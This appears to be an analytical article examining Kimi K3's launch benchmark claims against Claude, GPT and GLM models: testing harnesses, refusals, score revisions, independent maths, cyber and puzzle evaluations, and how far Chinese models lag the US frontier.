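The footnotes to Kimi's launch post give the source of most scores. The table sorts the 35 rows by who ran the tests and gives K3's wins and losses against Opus 4.8 in each group.

| Who ran the tests | Rows | Tests | K3 against Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot ran every model | 19 | MLS-Bench-Lite, Kimi Code Bench, DECK-Bench, MCP Atlas, AutomationBench, OfficeQA Pro, SpreadsheetBench 2, all 12 vision rows | 18–1 |
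| Moonshot ran K3 and copied some or all of the rivals' scores | 7 | DeepSWE, ProgramBench, Terminal-Bench, FrontierSWE, SWE-Marathon, PostTrainBench, BrowseComp | 7–0 |
| Artificial Analysis ran every model | 2 | GDPval-AA, AA-Briefcase | 2–0 |
| The launch notes don't say | 7 | DeepSearchQA, Toolathlon, JobBench, APEX-Agents, GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools | 3–4 |

Some placements in the first group are guesses. The notes say only that the vision scores are averages of several runs, which suggests that Moonshot ran those tests itself. DECK-Bench is an in-house test, so nobody else is likely to have run it.

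K3 did best in the 19 rows where Moonshot ran all the tests itself, but this may not be a sign of unfair testing. Twelve of those rows are vision tests, where Opus 4.8 was weak, and K3 also won every row in the next two groups.

Most of the scores Moonshot copied come from official leaderboards. It took rivals' scores for DeepSWE, FrontierSWE and PostTrainBench from the tests' own sites, and those for ProgramBench from Vals AI, which tests models independently. Fewer come from rivals' announcements. Moonshot took BrowseComp scores from Anthropic and OpenAI, Terminal-Bench scores for OpenAI's two models from OpenAI, and four of GLM-5.2's scores from Z.ai's launch post.

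Companies tend to present their own models at their best, so using a rival's published scores should favor the rival. On DeepSWE, Z.ai reported 46.2 for GLM-5.2, while the June leaderboard that theanonymousone linked to listed it at 44, plus or minus 2.

### Different harnesses

K3 ran in Kimi Code on six of the eight coding tests. No rival did.

| Coding test | K3's harness | American rivals' harnesses |
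|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Kimi Code | mini-SWE-agent |
| ProgramBench | Kimi Code | Not stated |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Kimi Code | Terminus 2 (Claude models), Codex (GPT models) |
| FrontierSWE | Kimi Code | Codex (Sol), not stated for the others |
| SWE-Marathon | Claude Code | Claude Code (Claude models), Codex (Sol), not stated for GPT-5.5 |
| PostTrainBench | Claude Code | Claude Code (Fable 5), Codex (Sol), not stated for the others |
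| MLS-Bench-Lite | Kimi Code | Claude Code (Claude models), Codex (GPT models) |
| Kimi Code Bench 2.0 | Kimi Code | Claude Code (Claude models), Codex (GPT models) |

There is a good argument for testing each model in its maker's harness. Most people who pay for Sol to write code will use it in Codex, and K3 can become unstable in a harness that drops its earlier reasoning, so a score from a poorly matched harness would reflect the harness's fault. The official leaderboard of Agents' Last Exam, another agentic test, also uses each maker's harness, pairing K3 with Kimi Code, the GPT models with Codex and the Claude models with Claude Code. But the score then reflects both the model and the software. A company that wants to put K3 into its own tools would learn more from a test that ran every model in the same simple harness.

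Several of K3's scores can be checked against a second setup:

| Test | K3 in the launch table | K3 in another setup | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 67.5 in Kimi Code | 67.3 in mini-SWE-agent | −0.2 |
| Kimi Code Bench 2.0 | 72.9 in Kimi Code | 73.7 in Claude Code | +0.8 |
| BrowseComp | 91.2 with a shortened record | 90.4 with the full record | −0.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3 in Kimi Code | 85.0, measured by Artificial Analysis | −3.3 |

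The DeepSWE result is the best evidence in Moonshot's favour. Epoch AI says every current entry on that leaderboard uses the mini-SWE-agent harness, so K3's 67.3 is directly comparable with the rivals' scores. The 0.2-point difference equals about one attempt out of 452. K3 still beat Opus 4.8 by more than eight points and tied with GPT-5.5.

Terminal-Bench is the exception, because Moonshot took the Claude models' scores from Artificial Analysis but used its own result for K3. Almost all of K3's 3.7-point lead over Opus 4.8 came from this difference in setup. When Artificial Analysis' score is used for K3 too, the lead is 0.4 points, less than one of the 89 tasks is worth. Moonshot did choose the best score it could find for each rival across harnesses, so it wasn't trying to make them look weak.

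On BrowseComp, the difference is in how the software handles a long search. Once the record of what K3 had read and done reached 300,000 tokens, the software condensed it so that K3 could continue. Moonshot says it took this strategy from Anthropic's tests. Without condensing, K3 scored 90.4, which equaled the score OpenAI reported for Sol and was still about six points above Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. K3's first place on this test therefore depended on the condensing.

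K3 and Opus 4.8 also used the same harness, Claude Code, on four tests that Moonshot ran. K3 led by 2 points on SWE-Marathon, 3.2 on SpreadsheetBench 2 and 2 on Kimi Code Bench (using K3's score of 73.7), and trailed by 0.6 on OfficeQA Pro. Since Claude Code is Anthropic's product, any advantage from it should have gone to Opus 4.8. K3's leads here are smaller than in its best coding results, but they suggest that it was slightly better than Opus 4.8 even in Anthropic's harness.

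Two tests of office-type work had the most even conditions. On MCP Atlas, every model had the same 500 tasks, 100-turn limit and AI judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. All six models scored between 82.6 and 84.7. On AutomationBench, Moonshot gave every model the same 600 public tasks and followed the test's official setup. K3 came first with 30.8, about seven tasks ahead of Sol. K3 also came first on Artificial Analysis' version of the test, which gives partial credit.

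### Different chips and adjusted tasks

SWE-Marathon and PostTrainBench include work on AI chips. Moonshot ran both benchmarks on the H20, a slower chip that NVIDIA designed for sale in China under US export rules.

Some SWE-Marathon tasks require the model's program to reach a certain speed, and a limit set for a faster chip could make a good program fail on an H20. Moonshot therefore adjusted the speed limits, reference solutions and software environments for those tasks. According to Kimi's model card, Moonshot did not change the checks for correctness and cheating. The card says Moonshot started from the tasks as they stood on 9 July, before the final version 1.1, but Kimi's updated launch post says it started from version 1.1.

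K3, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Sol were all tested on the adjusted tasks, so the new chip doesn't make the comparison among them unfair. But the chip makes K3's score of 42 hard to compare with GLM-5.2's 13, which Moonshot copied from Z.ai, or with GPT-5.5's unsourced 14.

In PostTrainBench, a model has to improve a smaller language model by training it further. The official setup uses NVIDIA's H100. Moonshot ran K3, Fable 5 and Sol three times each on slower H20s and copied the official scores for Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2. The hardware difference probably worked against K3, which could do less training than Opus 4.8 if the time limit was the same. K3 still scored 36.6 to Opus 4.8's 34.1.

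### Refusals and fallbacks

Both American companies' safeguards affected the results on Kimi Code Bench 2.0, because its 80 tasks include some on cybersecurity. Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on 13 tasks and refused one. Sol's "cyber guard" blocked ten, and GPT-5.5 refused three. The model card reports no refusals for K3.

Sol suffered most. It scored 64.8, eight points below K3. If Moonshot gave no credit for the ten blocked tasks, Sol earned all its points on the other 70, and its average there was

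64.8 × 80 / 70 = 74.1

With refused tasks excluded, Sol's score is slightly above K3's in either harness. K3's score on the same 70 tasks is unknown, so this doesn't prove that Sol was the better programmer, but refusals can account for all of K3's lead. The same calculation raises GPT-5.5 from 69.0 to 71.7, about a point below K3. Whether to make this correction depends on the reader's purpose. For a security company whose requests Sol blocks, the uncorrected 64.8 is the better measure because the company gets nothing from a refusal.

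Fable 5 scored 35 on SWE-Marathon, where it fell back to Opus 4.8 on seven of the 20 tasks. The fallbacks don't fully explain that score. Opus 4.8 scored 40 by itself, so if the seven tasks were typical, the fallbacks shouldn't have pulled Fable 5's score below 40.

Switching models partway through a long job may hurt performance, because the second model has to continue work it didn't plan. The seven tasks may also have been unusually hard for Opus 4.8. Or it may have been luck, since a single task is worth five points. The pattern appeared again on Agents' Last Exam, where the leaderboard marks 40 percent of Fable 5's tasks as downgraded. Fable 5 scored 25.7 and Opus 4.8 scored 27.0.

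K3 beat Fable 5 on three coding tests at launch, but each win has a problem. On SWE-Marathon, Fable 5 did only two-thirds of the tasks without a fallback. On Terminal-Bench, K3 loses by three points when both scores come from Artificial Analysis. K3's one-point lead on ProgramBench came from a different setup, and there is no known second result for K3. Fable 5 was probably the better model on nearly every coding test in Moonshot's table.

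The refusals also help explain why Moonshot ranked K3 below Sol even though K3 won more rows. K3's two largest coding wins over Sol were on FrontierSWE and Kimi Code Bench. The Kimi Code Bench win may be due entirely to the cyber guard. K3's other four coding wins were by three points or less.

### GPT-5.5's effort setting and the asterisks

Running GPT-5.5 at xhigh probably didn't handicap it, although every other model's column is labelled "max". Tabbit's *Technical report offers many numbers, but cross-harness ranking is unsafe* (2026) quotes the heading of the main table in Moonshot's technical report, "All maxed out on thinking effort: max or xhigh." Moonshot evidently regarded xhigh as GPT-5.5's highest setting.

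The column headings are less reliable for scores that Moonshot copied from elsewhere. On Agents' Last Exam, which Moonshot added to the table on 27 July, Fable 5 ran at xhigh, although its column is headed "max". The same may be true of DeepSWE, since Together AI reports 69.9 for Fable 5 at xhigh, close to the 70.0 in Moonshot's table.

The launch post puts asterisks on some rival models' scores but doesn't explain them. All four American models have them on OfficeQA Pro and SpreadsheetBench 2. On Humanity's Last Exam, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 have them, but Fable 5 and Sol don't. The asterisks most likely mark scores that Moonshot measured itself because it had no published figure to copy. The footnotes support this for the two office tests by naming the harness each rival ran in. But GLM-5.2 has no asterisks on those tests, although the footnotes name its harness too. Moonshot also ran every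 model on MCP Atlas and AutomationBench without adding asterisks, so it didn't mark its own measurements consistently.

If this reading is right, Moonshot itself ran Opus 4.8 on Humanity's Last Exam, where K3 had its clearest loss to that model, by 6.3 points. That would be some evidence that Moonshot tested honestly. The asterisks were gone by the time Moonshot published the model card, but the scores they had marked were the same.

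### Moonshot's own tests

Three of the benchmarks Moonshot reported at launch were its own: Kimi Code Bench 2.0, DECK-Bench and PerceptionBench. A company that writes a test knows what is in it and can keep improving its model until the score goes up. If the tasks are private, outsiders can't repeat the test.

K3 came second on all three of Moonshot's own tests, behind Fable 5 on the first and Sol on the other two. Moonshot could easily have picked tests that favored K3 more if it had wanted them for advertising, although Kimi Code Bench did make Sol look weak for a reason that Moonshot disclosed only after launch day. DECK-Bench is missing from the model card. Moonshot used Kimi Code Bench again in October, reporting 77.1 for K3.1 Pro in Claude Code, according to LLM Reference's *Kimi Code Bench v2*. K3 scored 73.7 in the same harness, so the fair estimate of the improvement is 3.4 points,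 not the 4.2 points implied by K3's 72.9 in the main table.

The technical report adds a fourth in-house test, Kimi Webdev Bench. K3 and Opus 4.8 built websites in Claude Code, and reviewers compared the results without knowing which model had made which. Tabbit reports that K3 won 58.6 percent of the comparisons, tied 13.8 percent and lost 27.6 percent. Counting each tie as half a win gives K3 65.5 percent. Arena's ratings provide an unusually good outside check. In early August, they predicted that K3 would get 65 percent of the votes against Opus 4.8.

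Such close agreement is partly luck. The three percentages exactly match 17 wins, 4 ties and 8 losses, so there may have been as few as 29 comparisons. With only 29, K3's true share could be anywhere from about 50 to 80 percent. Still, Moonshot's reviewers and Arena's voters leaned the same way.

### What changed between 16 and 27 July

The model card that Moonshot published with the weights had a longer table than the one at launch, and several scores had changed. K3's scores rose on four of the rows in the launch table and fell on none.

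| Test | Model | 16 July | 27 July | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon-Verified | K3 | 73.2 | 76.5 | None |
| APEX-Agents | K3 | 37.6 | 41.0 | Scores now cited from outside sources |
| JobBench | K3 | 52.9 | 54.3 | None |
| JobBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5 | 45.4 | None |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Claude Fable 5 | 84.6 | 88.0 | None |
| GDPval-AA v2 | K3 | 1,668 | 1,686 | Newer ratings, from 23 July |
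| GDPval-AA v2 | Claude Fable 5 | 1,760 | 1,747 | Newer ratings, from 23 July |

The changes on Toolathlon and APEX-Agents mattered most. K3 had trailed Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Sol on both benchmarks, and it now beat all three, though it led Opus 4.8 by only 0.3 points on Toolathlon. Of the five rows where K3 had originally trailed Opus 4.8, it still trailed on three, OfficeQA Pro and the two for Humanity's Last Exam.

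The launch notes gave no source for APEX-Agents. The model card cites Artificial Analysis and the test's own leaderboard as of 23 July, so K3's higher score seems to come from an outside run. That makes it more trustworthy than the score it replaced, and the change suggests that Moonshot had at first underrated its own model. The increase on Toolathlon is harder to trust, because K3's score rose by 3.3 points while all its rivals' scores stayed the same, and Moonshot didn't say whether it had repeated the test, changed the setup or corrected a mistake. It is safest to call K3 and Opus 4.8 tied on Toolathlon.

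The change to Fable 5's Terminal-Bench score cut K3's lead over it from 3.7 points to 0.3. In the launch table, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 both scored 84.6, so Moonshot may have entered Opus 4.8's result twice. Both versions of the table cite the same source for the two models.

GDPval-AA scores changed because the benchmark's Elo-style ratings shift as judges compare more work. The five rivals each lost 3 to 13 points, while K3 gained 18. Fable 5's lead over K3 shrank from 92 points to 61, which means judges would be expected to prefer K3's work to Fable 5's 41 percent of the time, up from 37 percent.

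Moonshot also later disclosed more about its methods. The notes of 16 July didn't mention the H20 chips, the 35 percent of SWE-Marathon tasks on which Fable 5 fell back, or the refusals on Kimi Code Bench, so anyone comparing K3 with Fable 5 or Sol on launch day lacked this information. The updated launch post says Sol's cyber guard stopped 10 percent of the Kimi Code Bench tasks, while the model card gives the figure as ten out of 80, or 12.5 percent.

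### How closely did outside results match?

The model card added 16 rows to those in the launch table. For nine of them, Moonshot cites outside results for both K3 and its rivals: five from Artificial Analysis, three from Vals AI and one from the Agents' Last Exam leaderboard. Together with GDPval-AA, AA-Briefcase and APEX-Agents, that makes twelve rows that don't depend on Moonshot's testing. One of the twelve is the banking test in the Artificial Analysis index, where K3 scored 33.4, in line with the score of about 33 implied by its index total.

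| Rival | Rows K3 won, out of 12 | Rows K3 lost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4 | 8 |

These results look much like Moonshot's own. K3 was consistently ahead of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and Fable 5 was ahead of K3. K3's only loss to GPT-5.5 was on CritPt, the physics test, where it scored 23.4 to GPT-5.5's 27.1. Some of its wins over Opus 4.8 were tiny, such as 44.2 to 43.8 on Legal Research Bench and 54.4 to 53.9 on Finance Agent, both from Vals AI. On Agents' Last Exam, K3 scored 28.3, between Sol's 29.6 and Opus 4.8's 27.0.

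Moonshot still decided which outside tests to include. For example, it left out Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge, on which K3's hallucination rate had risen. However, K3's result on a broader measure, Vals AI's overall index, is consistent with the twelve rows. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* reports that K3 came second of 39 models on it, with 74.7 percent.

DeepSWE has the most detailed outside results. Together AI, which sells access to open-weight models and so benefits when they do well, reports a score of 68.5 percent for K3 under the test's official scoring, a point above Moonshot's figure. K3 was 1.4 points behind Fable 5 when each attempt counted separately. When a model got credit for any task it solved at least once in four attempts, K3 solved 101 of the 113 tasks (89.4 percent), Fable 5 solved 100 (88.5 percent), and Sol solved 97, so K3 led Fable 5 by only one task.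 K3 could solve about as many of these problems as the best American models, but a little less dependably than Fable 5.

The benchmark version matters less for DeepSWE than it did for SWE-Marathon. Moonshot used DeepSWE 1.1, which checks each finished program in a clean environment and drops some unreliable tests. Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) reports that the models' scores and rankings stayed close to those from the first version.

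Tabbit concludes that nobody should rank models on scores from different harnesses. That is right for gaps of a point or two, but too strict for K3's 8.5-point lead over Opus 4.8 on DeepSWE, which barely changed in the leaderboard's own harness.

The comparison is harder to judge on FrontierSWE, where K3 had its largest coding lead over Opus 4.8. Moonshot ran K3 in Kimi Code and Sol in Codex, and copied the other scores from the leaderboard. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a new version from September that runs every model five times on each task in the same minimal harness, which removes the mismatch for later models. But the new version has 34 tasks, twice as many as the old one, and a different scoring scale, so its results can't be used to check K3's July score of 81.2.

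## Where did independent testers find Kimi K3 far behind?

Independent testers found Kimi K3 far behind the best American models in research-level mathematics, on simulated cyberattacks and on abstract puzzles. It solved about 39 percent of Epoch AI's hardest mathematics problems, while Claude Fable 5 solved 88 percent. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American government evaluation, reports that K3 scored 32 percent on a test where the leading American models averaged about 76 percent.

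None of these tests was in Moonshot's launch table. The blogger scaling01 (2026) pointed out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the table's 35 rows included no tests of cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, pure reasoning or serious mathematics. The closest to a serious mathematics test was MathVision, on which K3 and all four American models scored above 86 percent.

| Test | What the model has to do | Kimi K3 | Leading American models | GLM-5.2 |
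|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level maths problems | about 39% | Fable 5: 88%; GPT-5.5: about 75% | – |
| ExploitBench | Turn known software flaws into working attacks | 32.2% | 76.2% on average | 24.4% |
| The Last Ones | Attack a simulated company network in 32 steps | 17 steps on average | 28.5 steps on average | 11 steps on average |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Work out the hidden rule in a visual puzzle | 60.4% | GPT-5.6: 92.5%; Fable 5: 89.2% | – |

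### Research-level mathematics

FrontierMath is a set of 338 original problems by expert mathematicians, and Tier 4 contains the 43 hardest. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI normally reports results on the 41 Tier 4 problems that aren't public, so K3's 39 percent means it solved about 16.

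The model can reason at length and run Python code before it submits a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number. It gets one point if the answer is right and none otherwise. Nobody checks the reasoning, so a model could score with a flawed argument, but a model is unlikely to guess many such answers.

The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that both models ran in Epoch AI's standard harness at maximum reasoning effort. Fable 5's score corresponds to about 36 problems and GPT-5.5's to about 31. K3's result came out within days of its launch, when maximum effort was its only setting. The Decoder also reported that some OpenAI models came close to 90 percent, which probably refers to GPT-5.6 Sol, since GPT-5.5 scored much lower.

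The gap is too large to be explained by chance, although each score is imprecise because the test has 41 problems. The 49-point difference between K3 and Fable 5 has a standard error of about 9 points, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 31 to 67 points. GPT-5.5's lead of about 36 points over K3 is also more than three times its standard error. According to scaling01, Epoch AI's preliminary results also put K3 behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older.

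On 12 June, Epoch AI corrected 12 FrontierMath Tier 4 problems and removed seven, so earlier scores aren't comparable with K3's. OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which describes the older version, says OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems, with their solutions. That access could have helped OpenAI's models, though there was no sign of this when Epoch AI tested GPT-5 Pro. It solved eight problems over two runs, including five of the 20 that OpenAI had never seen. Anthropic had no such access, so access can't explain Fable 5's 88 percent.

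The token limit may have lowered K3's score. A model has one million tokens per problem, counting input and output, and must submit an answer once it reaches 660,000. K3 tends to use a lot of tokens. On long office projects, it wrote almost three times as many per task as K2.6, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). If K3 often had to stop early on the maths problems, its score understates what it could do with a higher limit. But it would have needed 20 more correct answers to match Fable 5, and the limit seems unlikely to account for that many.

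### The joint cyber assessment

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test advanced AI models. They published their assessment of K3 on 23 July, four days before the weights came out, and updated it on 12 August. They called it preliminary and ran only some of their tests because of how K3 was hosted.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 scored 32.2 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 76.2 for the leading American models and 24.4 for GLM-5.2. The benchmark, from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 flaws discovered since 2023 in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model starts with a known flaw and tries to develop a working attack. It gets credit for partial progress, measured on 16 capabilities, according to TechInformed.

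K3 got all its credit from partial progress. It never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the leading American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. K3 might still succeed occasionally, but its true success rate on tasks like these was probably below about 7 percent.

The second test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI and CAISI estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Each model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts and averaged 17 steps across all ten, so the other nine averaged about 15.

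Four closed models had completed this simulation in earlier tests, and the two most reliable did so in six and seven of ten attempts. Because K3 succeeded only once, its real completion rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. Later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed notes, so reaching step 17 doesn't mean K3 did half the work.

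The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately built a route through it. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended business networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The test doesn't show that K3 could get into a well-defended company.

K3 beat GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model in this field, on both tests, but it was closer to GLM-5.2 than to the leading American models. On ExploitBench, it was 8 points ahead of GLM-5.2 and 44 points behind the American models. In the network simulation, it was six steps ahead of GLM-5.2 and 11.5 steps behind the American models.

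K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. CAISI had reached the same conclusion about GLM-5.2's safeguards against developing exploits. Better refusals would offer limited protection in an open-weight model, because people with the weights can often train the refusals away.

### Cyber tests after the weights came out

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, ran K3 on its own hardware once the weights were available. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes three sets of tests. K3 did well on the first, which consists of limited technical problems. On the second, CyScenarioBench, K3 was the first open-weight model in Irregular's tests to complete a multi-stage attack scenario, and Irregular verified the result. GLM-5.2 had completed none. The third, FrontierCyber, requires new research on real software, and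 K3 made progress but did not complete any of the tests.

These findings agree with the government assessment but are less precise, because Irregular gives no percentages for K3 and no scores for individual rivals. It does say that the strongest closed models still had a clear advantage on the hardest tests. No publicly tested model could solve anything on CyScenarioBench at the end of 2025, and closed models began to do so in early 2026.

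AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, said the institute intended to give K3 the same fuller evaluation as GLM-5.2 once K3's weights were released. AISI had tested GLM-5.2 on 70 shorter security tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated networks. As of 25 November, the only assessment of K3 on AISI's list of publications was still the preliminary one. A full evaluation can also cover general ability, answers to sensitive biological questions and resistance to attempts to hijack the model while it works, as CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 did.

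### Abstract puzzles

ARC Prize, a non-profit, publishes visual puzzles designed to test reasoning about unfamiliar problems. The model sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need almost no factual knowledge.

Kimi K3 scored 94.5 percent on the older ARC-AGI-1 and 60.4 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's page on the model. Both scores were records for open-weight models as of 31 July. ARC Prize used puzzles that it doesn't publish, so K3 is unlikely to have seen them in training.

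The American models GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 were far ahead of K3 on the harder set. ARC Prize's *Results* lists them at 92.5 and 89.2 percent. K3 tied with Gemini 3.6 Flash, one of Google's lighter models, and beat another American model, Grok 4.5, by about 8 points. By October, a small DeepSeek model had reached 78.1 percent, well above K3.

K3 scored 55.0 percent on ARC-AGI-2 at high reasoning effort but only 12.4 percent at low effort. At the end of July, ARC Prize was still testing K3 on ARC-AGI-3, a newer interactive benchmark, and its November table has no ARC-AGI-3 score for K3.

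### Other tests

The research organisation METR estimates the length of the tasks that an AI agent can complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs for them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* had no estimate for K3 as of 13 August. It also had none for GPT-5.5, and METR says it cannot test every notable model, so the missing estimate is not evidence of how good K3 was.

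K3 scored zero on a tax-work benchmark in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, which counts an attempt only if it meets at least 95 percent of the requirements. Even the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed only 10.8 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8 percent of the time. All the American models near the top came out after K3, so the result doesn't show that K3 was worse at tax work than its rivals in July.

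### Why was the gap so much wider here?

On web pages and office work, K3 was close to the best American models or ahead of them. It was far behind in mathematics, and the choice of opponents can't explain the difference, because Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 were in both comparisons. On GDPval-AA, the office-work test, Artificial Analysis rated K3 174 points above GPT-5.5, so judges would be expected to prefer K3's work about 73 percent of the time. On Tier 4, the mathematics test, GPT-5.5 solved almost twice as many problems as K3.

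The cyber comparison is less direct. AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure their full capabilities, but customers used the models with those safeguards on. The text of the assessment also doesn't name the leading American models or give separate scores for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The assessment is good evidence that K3 was well behind the strongest American systems, but it doesn't establish how K3 compared with each model in Moonshot's table or with what customers could use.

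Task difficulty explains part of the pattern. ARC Prize's two sets contain the same kind of puzzle, but K3 trailed Fable 5 by 4 points on the easier set and 29 points on the harder one. As with the old and new versions of Terminal-Bench, the easier test left little room for a large lead.

K3 was weaker even on the easier ARC puzzles, though the high scores made the difference look small. It failed 5.5 percent of them, while Fable 5 failed 1.5 percent. On the harder set, K3 failed 39.6 percent and Fable 5 failed 10.8 percent. K3 therefore failed about 3.7 times as often as Fable 5 on both sets. The exact match is partly luck, since Fable 5 failed so few of the easier puzzles. Compared with GPT-5.6, K3 failed 2.2 times as often on the easier set and 5.3 times as often on the harder one.

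Votes can similarly hide a difference between models. If someone asks for a simple shopping page and both models can build one, the vote depends on which page the person likes better. A model that could also have handled a much harder request gets no credit for it. Ethan Mollick, quoted in *On Kimi K3* by the blogger thezvi, complained at launch that people were judging K3 by easy benchmarks and preference ratings instead of very hard problems.

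But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because K3 came first on SpreadsheetBench 2 and AutomationBench, where no model reached 35 percent. Those tasks may be hard for a different reason. A model can fail an office assignment by overlooking one of many requirements, while a research-level maths problem may depend on an idea that the model never finds. K3 may have been better at careful, extended work than at finding such ideas. This is only a guess, but it fits the results in mathematics and on the ARC puzzles.

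Moonshot's training priorities may have contributed. Kimi's launch post says the company built K3 for long coding jobs, knowledge work and reasoning. It also describes internal office-work tests based on problems that kept coming up when people used its agents. A team that measures this kind of work closely will probably improve its model's performance on it. But the post doesn't say how much advanced mathematics or security work was in the training data, so there is no direct evidence that Moonshot neglected either.

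The Decoder suggests a more specific reason for the weak cyber results. If K3 learned partly from Claude's answers, it would have seen few about hacking, because Anthropic's safeguards block them. That wouldn't explain the equally large gap in mathematics, which those safeguards don't target. A security tester quoted by thezvi guessed instead that K3 was bad at complex reasoning, since cyber tests mostly measure how well a model reasons about code. That would explain both gaps, but it is hard to reconcile with K3's good results on long programming tasks.

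Poor reliability over long tasks also contributed to the gap, at least in the cyber tests. Irregular attributes the remaining gap more to difficulty keeping a long operation on track and recovering from setbacks than to missing security knowledge. The network simulation supports this, because K3 completed every step once but usually stopped about halfway through. AISI cautions that where a model gets stuck doesn't show whether it lacked the skill for that step or lost track of its plan. But K3 didn't reach the highest level on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, which looks more like a missing skill than occasional unreliability.

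## Did the results show that Chinese models had caught up?

Kimi K3 had caught up with the best American models in a few kinds of work, but not overall. On launch day, voters preferred its web pages to those of any other model. On the Artificial Analysis index, it reached a level an American model had reached 37 days earlier. It was roughly three to five months behind on broader measures of ability, and at least seven months behind in research mathematics.

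### The reactions in July

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* made the boldest claim, that America's commanding lead was "gone". But its next sentence only put K3 level with models that had defined the American frontier "just weeks ago", which still leaves a gap of some weeks.

Axios contrasted this gap of a few weeks with an April estimate by CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. But CAISI had used its own set of tests, which it had not run on K3, so part of the apparent narrowing came from the change in tests.

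Anastasios Angelopoulos, the chief executive of Arena, said K3 might be the biggest release of the year, O'Brien reported. He also told The Information that it challenged the view that Chinese companies advance only by learning from American models. Arena's ranking was the main evidence for K3's lead, so he had an interest in people taking the ranking seriously. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, called K3 "a true frontier model" and expected it to bring open-weight models closer to the frontier than they had been since DeepSeek R1 in early 2025.

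Others thought the excitement was overdone. The technology analyst Patrick Moorhead compared it to the overreaction to DeepSeek. Ji and Pedone report in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* that Max Weinbach of Creative Strategies preferred GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model. He also pointed out that the hardware needed to run K3 well costs $4 million to $6 million per rack.

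US officials disagreed with Axios. After the joint British and American cyber assessment came out on 23 July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, posted that K3 was still behind the leading American models and that the United States continued to lead. The assessment tested only cyberattacks, so it supports his claim that K3 was behind in that area but can't support a general claim about AI.

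The Nasdaq Composite, an index of mostly technology shares, fell 1.4 percent on 17 July, the day after the launch. Technology shares were already falling and investors already worried about the cost of data centres, so K3 accounts for only part of the drop.

### How to turn a score into a lag

The usual way to measure the lag is to find the first American model that scored at least as high as the Chinese model and count the days between their releases. All the scores have to come from the same version of the same index.

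Kimi K3 scored 57 on version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis index. Claude Opus 4.8, released on 28 May, scored 56. The first public American model to reach 57 was Claude Fable 5, which scored 60. It was released on 9 June, 37 days before K3 came out on 16 July.

Counting from Fable 5 probably understates the lag, because Fable 5 was better than K3 and a weaker American model could have scored 57 earlier had one been released. Counting from Opus 4.8 instead gives 49 days, which overstates the lag. scaling01 gives the two figures as 1.2 and 1.6 months, and estimates 1.5 months by drawing a line between the two models.

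The answer also depends on which date counts as K3's release. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, and counting to that date adds eleven days to the gap. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses that date and puts K3 95 days behind. This is about twice the 48 days that the Artificial Analysis index gives for the same date, because Raschka uses Artificial Analysis's separate Progress Index, which is designed for comparing models over time. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 95 days before 27 July. GPT-5.5 was two points below K3 on the July index, but it had apparently reached K3's level on the Progress Index.

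The next table applies the same rule to five measures, counting to K3's launch on 16 July.

| Measure | First American model to reach K3's level | Released | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontend Code Arena | None before K3 | – | None |
| Artificial Analysis index, version 4.1 | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 1.2 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | GPT-5.5 (inferred from the date) | 23 April 2026 | 2.8 months |
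| Epoch Capabilities Index (estimated) | GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 4.4 months |
| FrontierMath | GPT-5.2 Pro or an earlier model | 11 December 2025 or before | At least 7.1 months |

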